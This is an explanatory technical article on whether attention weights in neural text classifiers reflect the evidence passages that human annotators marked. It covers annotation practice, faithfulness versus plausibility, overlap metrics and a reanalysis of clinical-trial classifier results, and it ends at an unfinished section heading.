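# Do attention weights show which evidence a neural text model uses?

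## Attention, marked evidence and what it means to use evidence

A neural text classifier takes a document and returns a label, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a drug lowered a measurement. Many such classifiers contain a component called attention, which gives each position in the text a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 1. It then averages the text into a single vector in which positions with larger weights count for more. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention for translation, where earlier networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences.

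Because every word has an attention weight, software can shade each word by its weight and show the shaded text beside the prediction. Many papers present this shading as the reason for the prediction. Part of that interpretation can be tested on datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the correct label.

### One document through an attentive classifier

Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) built a classifier of this kind in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. One of their documents reports a diabetes trial. The accompanying prompt names a treatment (liraglutide plus glimepiride), a comparator (rosiglitazone plus glimepiride) and an outcome (the ratio of proinsulin to insulin). The classifier must choose among three labels: the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference.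 The correct label is "decreased", and a doctor marked the supporting sentence, which reports greater reductions in the ratio with liraglutide.

The software first splits the report into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. An encoder then uses these vectors to produce a hidden state $h_t$ for each position $t$. In this classifier the encoder is a gated recurrent unit, a small network that processes the tokens from left to right and updates a list of 32 numbers at each one. The hidden state at a word therefore describes the word and some of what came before it. Bahdanau and colleagues ran their encoder in both directions, which gave each hidden state information about the whole sentence, especially the neighboring words.

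Next a scoring function turns each hidden state into a single number $e_t$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Trial reports in this collection average about 4,200 tokens, so equal weights would each be about 0.00024. The classifier then computes the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ and passes it to the output layer, which computes a probability for each label. In the trial classifier, the output layer also receives the prompt as three more vectors.

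Two scoring functions are common. Both compare the hidden state with a query $q$, a vector for whatever the text has to answer to, such as a question. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, write them in this form:

$$\text{additive:}\quad e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$$

$$\text{scaled dot-product:}\quad e_t = \frac{h_t \cdot q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

In the additive version, $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the learned parameters of a small network that maps the hidden state and the query to one number. The dot product increases as the two vectors align more closely. Here $m$ is the number of components in each vector, and the division keeps the scores in range. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $m$, so vectors with many components would produce extreme scores without the division. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017),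 in *Attention Is All You Need*, suspected that such scores push the softmax into a region where gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls.

Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019) point out in their survey, *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, that document classifiers often have no query. The attention score then depends on the hidden state alone. Lehman and colleagues tested attention with and without a query. In their data, 67% of articles have two or more prompts with different labels. One trial, for example, found that infliximab made no significant difference to menstrual pain but was associated with a significant increase in painkiller use. Without a query, attention gives an article the same weights for every prompt, so it cannot pick out the right sentence for each one.

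Ordinary training optimizes only for predicting the label. Because the objective has no term that rewards attention to the marked sentence, the model learns whatever attention weights help it predict the labels.

### Transformers have many sets of weights

In the transformer, the design that Vaswani and colleagues proposed, attention does most of the work of the encoder itself. Each position supplies a query, a key and a value, all computed from its current state. The query of one position meets the keys of all positions in a scaled dot product, the softmax gives the weights, and the weighted sum of the values feeds the new state of that position. In matrix form:

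$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. For a text of $n$ tokens this produces an $n \times n$ table of weights, in which every row sums to 1. A transformer layer computes several such tables in parallel. Each comes from a head, an attention unit with its own learned projections, and the layers stack on top of each other.

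Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, turned the transformer into a widely used classifier. Their smaller model has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 tables of attention weights for a single document, and the larger one has 24 layers of 16 heads, which gives 384. BERT also puts a special classification token in front of the text, and the output layer receives only that token's final hidden state. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) notes that this one vector has to carry everything from the input that the classifier needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites findings that other tokens and the middle layers hold useful information that the classification token drops.

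Displaying "the attention" of such a model requires choosing a layer, a head and a row. The classification token's row in the last layer is the most similar to the weights in the older classifiers, but by then the lower layers have already mixed information from other positions into each one. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two readings, the classification token's row and the average of all rows. With 144 heads, that already gives 288 possible heatmaps of one document from one prediction, before any averaging over heads or layers. A claim about where a transformer's attention falls is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which weights were used.

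### How people mark evidence

An evidence span, often called a rationale, is a passage that a human annotator marked as support for the correct label. The practice in text classification goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko's *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), which collected rationales so that classifiers could learn from fewer examples. Annotators highlighted the words in a film review that would tell someone whether to see the film. The guidelines told them to mark enough passages to give "convincing support" without hunting for every one, and allowed them to skim plot summaries.

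People took these instructions differently. Four annotators averaged between 5 and 11 passages per review. The annotator who marked the most passages overlapped with 80% of those chosen by the one who marked the fewest, who overlapped with 40% of the passages chosen by the first. In four cases, one annotator marked a passage as grounds for a positive label and another marked at least part of it as grounds for a negative one. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

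For the trial reports, Lehman and colleagues hired 16 doctors. One doctor found a reported result, wrote the prompt and the answer, and marked the supporting passage. A second answered the prompt independently and also marked a passage. A third checked both, and rejected 6.7% of the answers and 7.1% of the passages. The supporting passage was in the abstract only 40.5% of the time, so the doctors and the classifier had to work from the full article.

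In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) combined seven collections with marked evidence into one benchmark and distinguished two standards of marking. Sufficient marking covers enough text to justify the label, while comprehensive marking covers all the text that supports it. Under the sufficient standard, a classifier that gives its weight to an equally good but unmarked sentence appears to have missed the evidence. In six of the collections, agreement among annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement drops on more subjective material. Muscato and colleagues report 0.49 for the marked words in an English hate-speech collection and 0.62 in a Portuguese one, on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale.

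Annotation rules also affect which words get marked. In e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence if it implied the second, and could mark words only in the second if the pair was neutral. In some collections, nobody marked reasons at all. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) uses film-review snippets whose "rationales" come from sentiment scores that people had given to individual phrases. These spans cover 46% of the tokens.

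The marked spans record what convinced a person, however careful the procedure was. The annotators worked from the text and the label, without access to the classifier, which usually did not exist yet. The spans for a document therefore stay the same if someone trains a second classifier on it or breaks the first one.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Because of this gap, researchers distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it matches what people would point to, and faithful if it matches what the model relies on. A model relies on a part of the input if changing that part changes the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with human marking does not establish that a model relied on the marked text.

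Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, go further and want human judgment kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could recognize a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They worry most about cases such as a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and mistakes a convincing explanation for a faithful one. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and ask for faithfulness to be measured by degree instead of as a yes or no.

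### Three questions that can have different answers

For any one prediction, we can ask whether attention falls on the evidence, whether the prediction relies on the evidence, and whether the prediction is right. Some hypothetical classifiers, applied to the diabetes trial, show most of the ways one of these can be true without another.

Suppose that in the training data nearly every prompt about the proinsulin ratio had the label "decreased". A classifier could learn to give that answer from the prompt alone, since the prompt vectors go straight to the output layer. Its attention might still fall mostly on the doctor's sentence, so the heatmap would look right. The answer would also be correct, but deleting the sentence would not change it.

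It is just as easy to construct a case where the model relies on evidence that gets no attention weight. The encoder runs from left to right, so the hidden state at the full stop ending the marked sentence can summarise the whole sentence. If all the attention weight goes to the full stop and the doctor marked only the words, the marked words get no weight, yet the prediction depends on them.

A classifier can also use the right passage and get the answer wrong. The marked sentence reports that *reductions* were *greater* with liraglutide. If the classifier has learned to associate "greater" with the label "increased", it will wrongly choose that label because of this sentence, which supports a different one.

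A model can answer correctly without seeing all the evidence that annotators marked. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI later annotated. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to say whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67% right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. This was possible because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often used words that were associated with particular labels. "Nobody" and "no" were associated with contradiction, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with implication. The classifier never received the premise, although the e-SNLI annotators had to mark at least one word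 in it for both of those labels.

That result is about the data and doesn't show what a classifier does with the full input. Gururangan and colleagues tested three strong models of the time, splitting the test items by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had got them right. The best model scored 93% on the items that classifier had got right and 73% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the giveaway words. The gap fits that conclusion but does not quite prove it because, as they note, the easy items also contain genuine inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only the hypothesis also do well on items written by language models instead of crowd workers.

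### Why people read the weights as reasons

In translation, it was natural to read attention weights as showing which source words the model used. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French along the other. For "European Economic Area", the weights followed the reversed word order of the French "zone économique européenne". Anyone who knew both languages could check this match, and the paper said the weights show which source positions "were considered more important". Vaswani and colleagues also mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of their design.

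The habit then spread to classification, where each document has a single label and there is no dictionary to check the weights against. The model already computes the weights for every prediction, so getting them took no extra work, and pictures of them often looked right. For example, Jain and Wallace show a negative film review with heavy weight on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". But they argued in the same paper that such weights do not explain predictions, which started a dispute that Chaszczewicz (2023) still described as unsettled in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

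Later studies differ in what they change. Some leave the model as it is and add up the attention weights inside the marked evidence spans. This sum, called attention mass, measures where attention falls and can be compared with accuracy. Others replace a trained model's attention weights to see whether its prediction depends on them. They may also remove the marked passages from the text, or keep only those passages, to see whether the prediction depends on the evidence. A third group trains attention to match the spans, which raises the question of whether accuracy and reliance on the evidence change with the weights.

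## Measuring how much attention falls on the evidence

Lehman and colleagues measured attention mass in their trial classifiers. If $E$ is the set of evidence tokens in a document, the mass is

$$\text{mass} = \sum_{t \in E} \alpha_t$$

A mass of 1 means that all the weight lies inside the evidence spans. The mass can also serve as a training target. *Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) adds $-\log(\text{mass})$ to the training objective, computing the mass from the classification token's weights in the last layer. But the mass does not depend on which evidence tokens get the weight. A classifier that puts 90% of its attention on a comma in the sentence marked as evidence has the same mass as one that spreads 90% over the whole sentence.

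Lehman and colleagues also reported the evidence token AUC, the probability that a random evidence token gets a higher weight than a random other token. It is 0.5 if the weights are unrelated to the marking and 1 if every evidence token outranks every other token. The AUC depends only on the order of the weights, so squaring them all and rescaling them to sum to 1 would change the mass but not the AUC.

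Average precision depends on the order too, but mostly on the top of the list. Sort the tokens from the highest weight to the lowest, and at each evidence token work out what fraction of the tokens so far are evidence. Average precision is the mean of these fractions:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{j}{r_j}$$

where $m$ is the number of evidence tokens and $r_j$ is the rank of the $j$-th one. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) averages this over a dataset to get the mean average precision, or MAP. Other papers report AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which average precision approximates.

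The remaining measures need a cutoff that separates selected from unselected tokens. Recall at $k$ is the fraction of evidence tokens that are among the $k$ highest-weighted tokens, and precision at $k$ is the fraction of those $k$ tokens that are evidence. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of selected evidence tokens divided by the number of tokens that are selected, evidence, or both. Selecting a non-evidence token or missing an evidence token lowers IoU. All three measures ignore how large the weights are on either side of the cutoff.

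DeYoung and colleagues count a selected span as correct if its IoU with a marked span is above 0.5, and compute F1 from these matches. They consider an exact match too strict because one extra token rarely changes what a passage means. For very short passages, *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) instead measures how much searching it takes to find the first marked word by following the weights.

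### One document, four patterns of attention

These measures can disagree completely. The table shows their scores for four invented patterns of attention over an invented document of 4,200 tokens, about the length of a trial report. The document has 50 evidence tokens, so its evidence share is 50/4,200, or 1.2%. The last two columns are based on the 50 tokens with the most attention.

| Pattern | Mass | AUC | Average precision | Recall at 50 | IoU |
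|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal weights in random order | 1.2% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All evidence tokens moderately above all others | 4.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 unmarked tokens on top, then the evidence, then the rest | 5.7% | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| One evidence token with 90% of the weight, the other 49 ranked last | 90% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The 100 unmarked tokens in the third pattern could be a few sentences about a different outcome. They make up only 2.4% of the unmarked text, so they barely lower the AUC, but a reader who looked at the 50 darkest words in the heatmap would see none of the marked evidence. In a long document, an AUC close to 1 is therefore only a weak sign that the heatmap shows the right passage.

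The second pattern has a perfect order and a mass below 5%. Suppose that every evidence token outscores every other token by $d$ before the softmax. Then

$$\text{mass} = \frac{50e^d}{50e^d + 4150}$$

The AUC is 1 for any positive $d$, but the attention mass on the evidence is 4.7% at $d = 1.41$ and 12.5% at $d = 2.47$. It reaches 90% only at $d = 6.6$, when each evidence token has about 735 times the weight of any other token. Lehman and colleagues measured a mass between 5% and 13% in their attention classifiers. A mass in that range does not by itself show that attention failed to separate the evidence from the other tokens.

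Some classifiers don't use a softmax. In the version that Lehman and colleagues chose for pretraining, the network gives each token an independent score between 0 and 1, then divides each score by the total. Suppose it gives 0.9 to every evidence token and 0.07 to every other token in the illustrative document. These scores would distinguish the evidence very well, but the evidence scores add up to 45 and the others to 290.5, so the attention mass on the evidence is about 13%. Raising the evidence scores to 1 would increase it only to 15%. To reach 90% with evidence scores of 0.9, the other tokens would need scores of about 0.001.

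### Why mass needs the evidence share

A mass of 12.5% is large compared with the 1.2% that uniform attention would give. Papers that report mass should therefore also give the evidence share, and preferably the ratio of the two. This ratio is the average weight of an evidence token divided by the average weight of all tokens. It is about 4 for the mass of 4.7% above and about 10.5 for the mass of 12.5%.

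The share varies greatly between collections. The table uses the training data of the seven ERASER collections, as DeYoung and colleagues describe them. Its last column gives the ratio when all attention falls on evidence, which is 1 divided by the share.

| Collection | Task | Average tokens | Evidence share | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Findings of clinical trials | 4,761 | 1.3% | 75 |
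| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | 3,583 | 6.6% | 15 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative reviews | 774 | 9.4% | 11 |
| FEVER | Checking claims against a source | 327 | 20.0% | 5 |
| MultiRC | Questions that need several sentences | 303 | 17.4% | 6 |
| CoS-E | Commonsense questions | 28 | 26.6% | 4 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | 16 | 27.3% | 4 |

A mass of 30% would be 22 times the uniform level in the trial reports and barely above it in e-SNLI.

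The ratio still depends partly on document length. If the illustrative document had 420 tokens instead of 4,200, with the same 50 evidence tokens and the same $d$ of 2.47, the mass would rise from 12.5% to 62%, while the ratio would fall from 10.5 to 5.2. Dividing $\text{mass}/(1-\text{mass})$ by $\text{share}/(1-\text{share})$ gives $e^d$, or 11.8, in both documents. But for most purposes the plain ratio is easier to interpret, as long as the share is reported with it.

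Average precision also needs a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues gave tokens random scores and got an AUPRC of 0.014 on the trial reports and 0.074 on BoolQ, close to the share of tokens marked as evidence in each dataset. In short texts, random scoring gives an average precision further above this share. For a 25-word sentence with one marked word, the mean average precision of random orderings is 0.15, although the share is only 0.04.

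In ERASER, attention had an AUPRC of 0.506 on the trial reports, compared with 0.014 for random scores and 0.016 for gradients. Attention's high score is probably an artifact of tied weights. If all tokens have the same weight, the precision-recall curve has only two points: precision 1 at recall 0, by convention, and precision 0.014 at recall 1. The area under the straight line between them is 0.507. On BoolQ, ties would give about 0.54, and attention had 0.525.

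### Where to put the cutoff

Attention can rank the right words highly but still select words poorly once a cutoff is applied. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to recognize sentences that express uncertainty, then checked whether attention picked out the words that annotators had marked as signs of uncertainty. The best attention head scored 79.8 out of 100 on MAP, which measures ranking, but only 25.6 on F1, which measures the selection made with a cutoff.

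Two of their example sentences suggest why. In one, the head gave 0.37 to "seems" and 0.17 to "may", more than to any other word, so it ranked the words perfectly. The other sentence expressed no uncertainty, but the head gave 0.67 to "shown". The cutoff for this dataset was 0.32, so it missed "may" and wrongly selected "shown". MAP only compares words within a sentence, whereas a single cutoff also requires weights to be comparable across sentences.

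*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) treats AUPRC as an upper bound on agreement with people and F1 after a cutoff as a lower bound, because F1 depends heavily on how tokens are selected. Several papers use more than one cutoff. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) averages span overlap over 19 selection sizes, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports precision and recall for the top 10% to 50% of the input. Both also report results for selecting as many tokens as the annotators marked, which makes precision and recall equal but requires a count that would not exist for a new document.

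Selecting a fixed percentage of words by attention can limit how high the overlap score can go. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, studied pathology reports in which specialists had highlighted the text that showed where a cancer began, about 4% of the words. They measured how much the highlights overlapped with the top 10%, 5% and 2% of words by attention. In a report with 4% highlighted, at most 40% of the words in the top 10% can be evidence, and the top 2% can contain at most half of the evidence.

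In *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) selected the tokens with the most attention in film reviews. They set the fraction to select from the fraction that annotators had marked in separate development data. The selected tokens matched the marked ones with an F1 of 27.7%. Annotators marked under 10% of the text in this collection, so selecting the same number of tokens at random would give an F1 below 10%. Attention was clearly better than chance, but nearly three-quarters of the selected tokens were unmarked.

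### Which weights, and which tokens

In a transformer, the result also depends on the choice of head. Bujel and colleagues computed MAP for every head on annotated development data and reported the best one. This shows that some head ranks the evidence highly, but not that the model's attention as a whole does. Studies of large language models often select heads as well. Averaging across heads can hide a head that attends strongly to the evidence. If one head in a layer of 12 has a mass of 90% on the evidence and the other 11 have the uniform 1.2%, the average is under 9%.

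No single way of reading the weights works best everywhere. In the hate-speech models of Muscato and colleagues, the average of all rows worked better on the English collection and the classification token's row worked better on the Portuguese one. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) found that deep contextualization in the encoder below the attention layer, meaning the repeated mixing of information between positions, made attention match human marking less well.

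Softmax weights must sum to 1 even when the sentence contains no evidence. Bujel and colleagues suspect that this is why their head put 0.67 on "shown" and 0.10 on the full stop in the sentence without uncertainty. Weight on such tokens lowers the mass but doesn't necessarily indicate a reason for the prediction. Independent scores avoid this constraint, but when the researchers added an attention module with such scores on top of RoBERTa, it gave 0.99 to nearly every word of an uncertain sentence.

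Smaller decisions about tokens also change the result. Transformers split rare words into pieces, while annotators mark whole words. Metzner and colleagues gave each word the average weight of its pieces. Bujel and colleagues used the highest weight in their added module, a choice that favors words with many pieces. Some researchers might count the weight on a full stop inside an evidence span if it carries the meaning of the sentence before it, but others regard punctuation as uninformative. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) builds training targets in which nouns and verbs inside a span count 1.0, determiners 0.2 and punctuation 0.

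### Which passages count as evidence

The evidence share depends on how thoroughly people marked the text. DeYoung and colleagues hired medical professionals to mark all the supporting passages in some of the trial reports. In the validation data, the share was 1.4% under the original marking and 4.5% in the subset with exhaustive marking. For film reviews, the shares were 7.5% and 19.1%. The subsets contain fewer documents, so the comparison is not exact, but the original marking clearly left out much of the supporting text.

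Unmarked evidence seems to be common in pathology reports too. Metzner and colleagues trained one model on full reports and another on reports without the highlighted text, and both were 90.0% accurate. Most reports must contain other clues to the cancer site, and attention on those clues would have counted as a miss.

Disagreement among annotators limits how high an overlap score we can reasonably expect. Muscato and colleagues found an average IoU between annotators of only 0.35 in the English hate-speech collection and 0.67 in the Portuguese one. On one English post, three people marked six, eight and five words. A majority vote keeps six words, while the union of all three markings contains nine.

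Combining annotations differently can even reverse a comparison between models. Muscato and colleagues trained the same model design twice, once on majority-vote spans and once on the union of all annotators' spans. The majority version had an IoU of 0.14 and an AUPRC of 0.75, while the union version had 0.50 and 0.24. Either version could look much better, depending on which metric a paper reported.

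When the evidence changes with the prompt, attention that does not depend on the prompt cannot reach a high average mass. The trial reports have about four prompts each. Suppose one report has four prompts, each with a separate evidence span. Even if all the weight fell within those four spans, the average mass over the prompts would be 25%. A low mass could therefore reflect a classifier that finds all the reported results but cannot identify the one relevant to the prompt.

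### Overlap as proof of grounding in TeachPro

These measures all test whether attention is plausible, and faithful attention can score badly on them. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of "horror" in a film review. Horror films tend to get poor ratings, so a classifier can use the word to predict a negative review, but no expert would mark it as a reason. Attention on "horror" would lower the overlap with the marked spans while correctly showing what the classifier used.

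Researchers still use overlap to argue that a model bases its predictions on evidence. *TeachPro* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that rates students' comments about their professors as negative, neutral or positive on five aspects of teaching, such as expertise and classroom experience. Annotators rated 12,777 comments the same way and marked the phrases that justified each rating. The model uses a separate query vector for each aspect to compute attention over the comment.

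Wang and colleagues tested whether the predictions rested on real evidence "rather than spurious correlations" by comparing the marked phrases with the 20% of tokens that received the most attention for each aspect. During training, precision rose from 0.5–0.6 to about 0.8 for most aspects, and IoU rose from around 0.5 to 0.7–0.8. Attention also became more concentrated. They concluded that localized evidence in the text increasingly supported the model's decisions.

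They reported neither a random baseline nor the share of tokens marked as evidence, but the overlap is almost certainly well above chance. IoU cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one. With 20% of the tokens selected, an IoU of 0.7 is possible only if the marked phrases cover between 14% and 29% of the comment. Random selection would then have a precision of about 0.14 to 0.29, far below 0.8.

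Wang and colleagues report that recall fell slightly while precision rose, and suggest that the model learned to ignore peripheral words in the human marking. But with a fixed number of selected tokens, precision and recall for a single comment both depend on how many of those tokens are correct, so they must rise or fall together. The averages could diverge if the model improved on comments with long marked phrases and got worse on those with short ones. Wang and colleagues do not examine this possibility, and later in the same section they report that recall increased.

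More importantly, Wang and colleagues never changed the text or the attention weights to see whether the ratings changed. Removing the marked phrases could have shown whether the ratings depended on them. Without such a test, the overlap supports the claim that the attention looks plausible to people, but not the claim about spurious correlations. The model could attend to the phrase about classroom atmosphere and still base its rating on the general tone of the comment, which the encoder has already mixed into every token's representation.

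The model's design may also produce some of the overlap. The model blends each query with a summary of a snippet about the same aspect before the query attends to the full comment. The query then resembles the words of the snippet, which makes high attention on those words likely. According to the method section, software cuts these snippets from the comment, but the abstract describes the encoder's input as the human annotations. If the snippets are the marked phrases, the model receives the answer to the overlap test as part of its input. Removing the blending step lowered average accuracy from 80% to 77%, but Wang and colleagues did not report how well that version's attention matched the marked phrases.

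## Attention mass and accuracy compared in clinical-trial reports

TeachPro's overlap scores don't show whether a classifier that attends more to the evidence also gets more answers right. For each version of their trial classifiers that used attention, Lehman and colleagues reported the accuracy of its labels, the attention mass on the passages that doctors had marked, and the evidence token AUC.

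### The reports and the doctors' answers

The collection has 10,137 prompts about 2,419 articles. The doctors considered 3,525 articles and threw out 1,106, mostly because they did not describe a randomized trial. Of the three possible answers, "no significant difference" is right for 44% of the prompts.

The test data contain 965 prompts about 240 articles that are not in the training data. The main score is F1, computed separately for each label and then averaged, so the rarer labels count as much as the common one. A classifier that always chose "no significant difference" would score 0.195.

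In a pilot, three of the doctors answered 93 prompts with an agreement of only 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha. After feedback on systematic mistakes, they revised their answers, and agreement rose to 0.84. On 113 new prompts, it was 0.75. Agreement in the finished collection is 0.88, or 0.86 without the doctors who checked the others' work. All these figures measure agreement on the answers. Lehman and colleagues gave no such figure for the marked passages, although attention mass depends on which sentences the doctors chose.

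### How attention pretraining works

The basic classifier has no attention. It averages the word vectors of the treatment, the comparator and the outcome separately, producing three vectors, and uses a gated recurrent unit to encode the article as a fourth. A small network then computes the label from all four. Averaging worked well for the prompts, which have about 14 words, but very poorly for the articles.

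Lehman and colleagues added two versions of attention over the article. Plain attention has no query, while conditional attention uses the three prompt vectors as the query in the additive scoring function.

Both versions can learn their weights from the labels alone. Lehman and colleagues also tried attention pretraining, which uses the marked passages in a separate first stage:

1. Set the target $y_t$ of each token to 1 if it lies in the passage marked for the prompt, and to 0 otherwise. An article with four prompts appears four times, usually with different targets.
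2. Compute a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 for each token, and train the attention to reduce the average of $-y_t \log s_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-s_t)$ over all tokens.
3. After each pass through the training data, measure the evidence token AUC on held-out articles. Stop after 50 passes, or after ten without improvement, and keep the parameters with the best AUC.
4. Start the full classifier from these parameters, train all of it on the labels, and keep the version with the best F1 on held-out articles.

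As in ordinary training, nothing in the last step keeps attention on the evidence.

### More mass, about the same accuracy

The table gives the test scores, which are averages over five runs with different random starting values.

| Classifier | F1 | AUC | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression pipeline | 0.423 | 0.523 | 0.012 |
| Neural pipeline | 0.402 | 0.847 | 0.080 |
| Neural pipeline, conditioned on the prompt | 0.417 | 0.863 | 0.062 |
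| No attention | 0.440 | – | – |
| Plain attention | 0.508 | 0.759 | 0.047 |
| Plain attention, pretrained | 0.505 | 0.880 | 0.129 |
| Conditional attention | 0.505 | 0.706 | 0.059 |
| Conditional attention, pretrained | 0.520 | 0.836 | 0.125 |

Adding attention raised F1 by 0.068. Pretraining that attention to focus on the evidence changed F1 much less. With plain attention, pretraining nearly tripled the attention mass on the evidence, from 4.7% to 12.9%, but F1 fell by 0.003. With conditional attention, pretraining doubled the mass, from 5.9% to 12.5%, and F1 rose by 0.015 to the best score in the study. Even without pretraining, the mass was about four times what uniform attention would give.

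The gain of 0.015 is hard to distinguish from noise. Lehman and colleagues reported the spread between runs only for the validation data, where five runs of conditional attention scored between 0.477 and 0.513. If the test scores vary as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.008, so the gain is less than two standard errors. On the validation data, pretraining added only 0.003 with conditional attention, compared with 0.014 with plain attention.

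After pretraining, plain attention ranked the evidence tokens better than conditional attention did, as measured by AUC, even though it cannot use the prompt. It can only have learned the general features of reported results, such as comparisons and p-values. Those features are enough to rank the right sentence above most of the article, but not to identify the specific result relevant to the prompt.

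In the pipelines, one model selects the sentences that contain evidence, and another computes the label from those sentences alone. The conditioned neural pipeline had a higher AUC than three of the four attention classifiers but a lower F1 than the classifier without attention. The logistic regression pipeline ranked evidence barely better than chance, yet its F1 was slightly higher than that of either neural pipeline. If the first model in a pipeline selects the wrong sentences, the second doesn't receive the right one, whereas attention gives every token some weight.

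### Twenty variants on the validation data

Eight test scores are limited evidence of whether attention mass and accuracy are correlated. An appendix gives validation scores for 20 attention classifiers, including the two that learned from labels alone and 18 with different forms of pretraining. It lists the same mean for precision as for recall even where their ranges differ, so F1 is the only usable accuracy score.

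Some variants differ only in the tokens used for pretraining. When all tokens are used, about 99% of the targets are 0. Balanced training instead uses equal numbers of evidence and non-evidence tokens, which tends to raise the scores of non-evidence tokens and so lower the mass. Lehman and colleagues also varied how they chose the best point in pretraining, using the highest AUC, the highest mass, or the lowest entropy (the most concentrated weights).

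| Attention | Chosen by | Mass, all tokens | F1, all tokens | Mass, balanced | F1, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | AUC | 0.131 | 0.497 | 0.062 | 0.500 |
| Plain | Mass | 0.128 | 0.493 | 0.055 | 0.484 |
| Plain | Entropy | 0.117 | 0.472 | 0.046 | 0.470 |
| Conditional | AUC | 0.120 | 0.501 | 0.051 | 0.503 |
| Conditional | Mass | 0.137 | 0.509 | 0.064 | 0.504 |
| Conditional | Entropy | 0.171 | 0.482 | 0.032 | 0.454 |

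In every row, the balanced version has less than half the attention mass. F1 changes by less than 0.01 in the first five rows, but in the last row it falls by 0.028, and the mass falls by a factor of five. The variant with the highest mass of all 20 (0.171) is also in that row, and its F1 of 0.482 is about the same as that of plain attention without pretraining (0.483).

The remaining six variants trained attention directly to increase the mass. One of them ended with a mass of only 0.044 and an F1 of 0.508, almost equal to the appendix's best score of 0.509, from a variant with three times the mass. Three others ended with a mass of 0.004 or less, well below that of uniform attention, and an F1 of about 0.435.

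Across all 20 variants, the correlation between attention mass and F1 is 0.58. Without the three variants whose attention had moved almost entirely off the evidence, it is 0.23, which is not distinguishable from zero with only 17 points. Accuracy therefore seems to be poor when almost no attention is on the evidence. But once the mass is a few times the uniform level, it is little help in predicting which classifier is more accurate.

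### Attention drifts away from the evidence again

Lehman and colleagues plotted the AUC after every pass through the training data. For both pretrained versions, it peaked during pretraining and dropped steeply when training on the labels began. They suggested that this was a kind of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one skill while it learns another. The pretrained classifiers still ended with a much higher AUC than the others.

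So these classifiers learned to label the articles while their attention got worse at ranking the evidence. One explanation is that the labels did not require much attention to the evidence, perhaps because many answers could be inferred from the prompt. But the recurrent unit also changes during training. It may have carried information about the reported result to an unmarked token just after the passage, and attention may have shifted to that token.

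Lehman and colleagues also tried to keep attention in place by freezing its parameters after pretraining, so that training on the labels could change only the rest of the network. They wrote that this "performed poorly" and gave no scores. The marked tokens might be a poor source of information for predicting the label. The result might also be a side effect of freezing only part of the network, since fixed attention parameters can produce quite different weights if training alters the hidden states.

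### What the gap to the oracle can show

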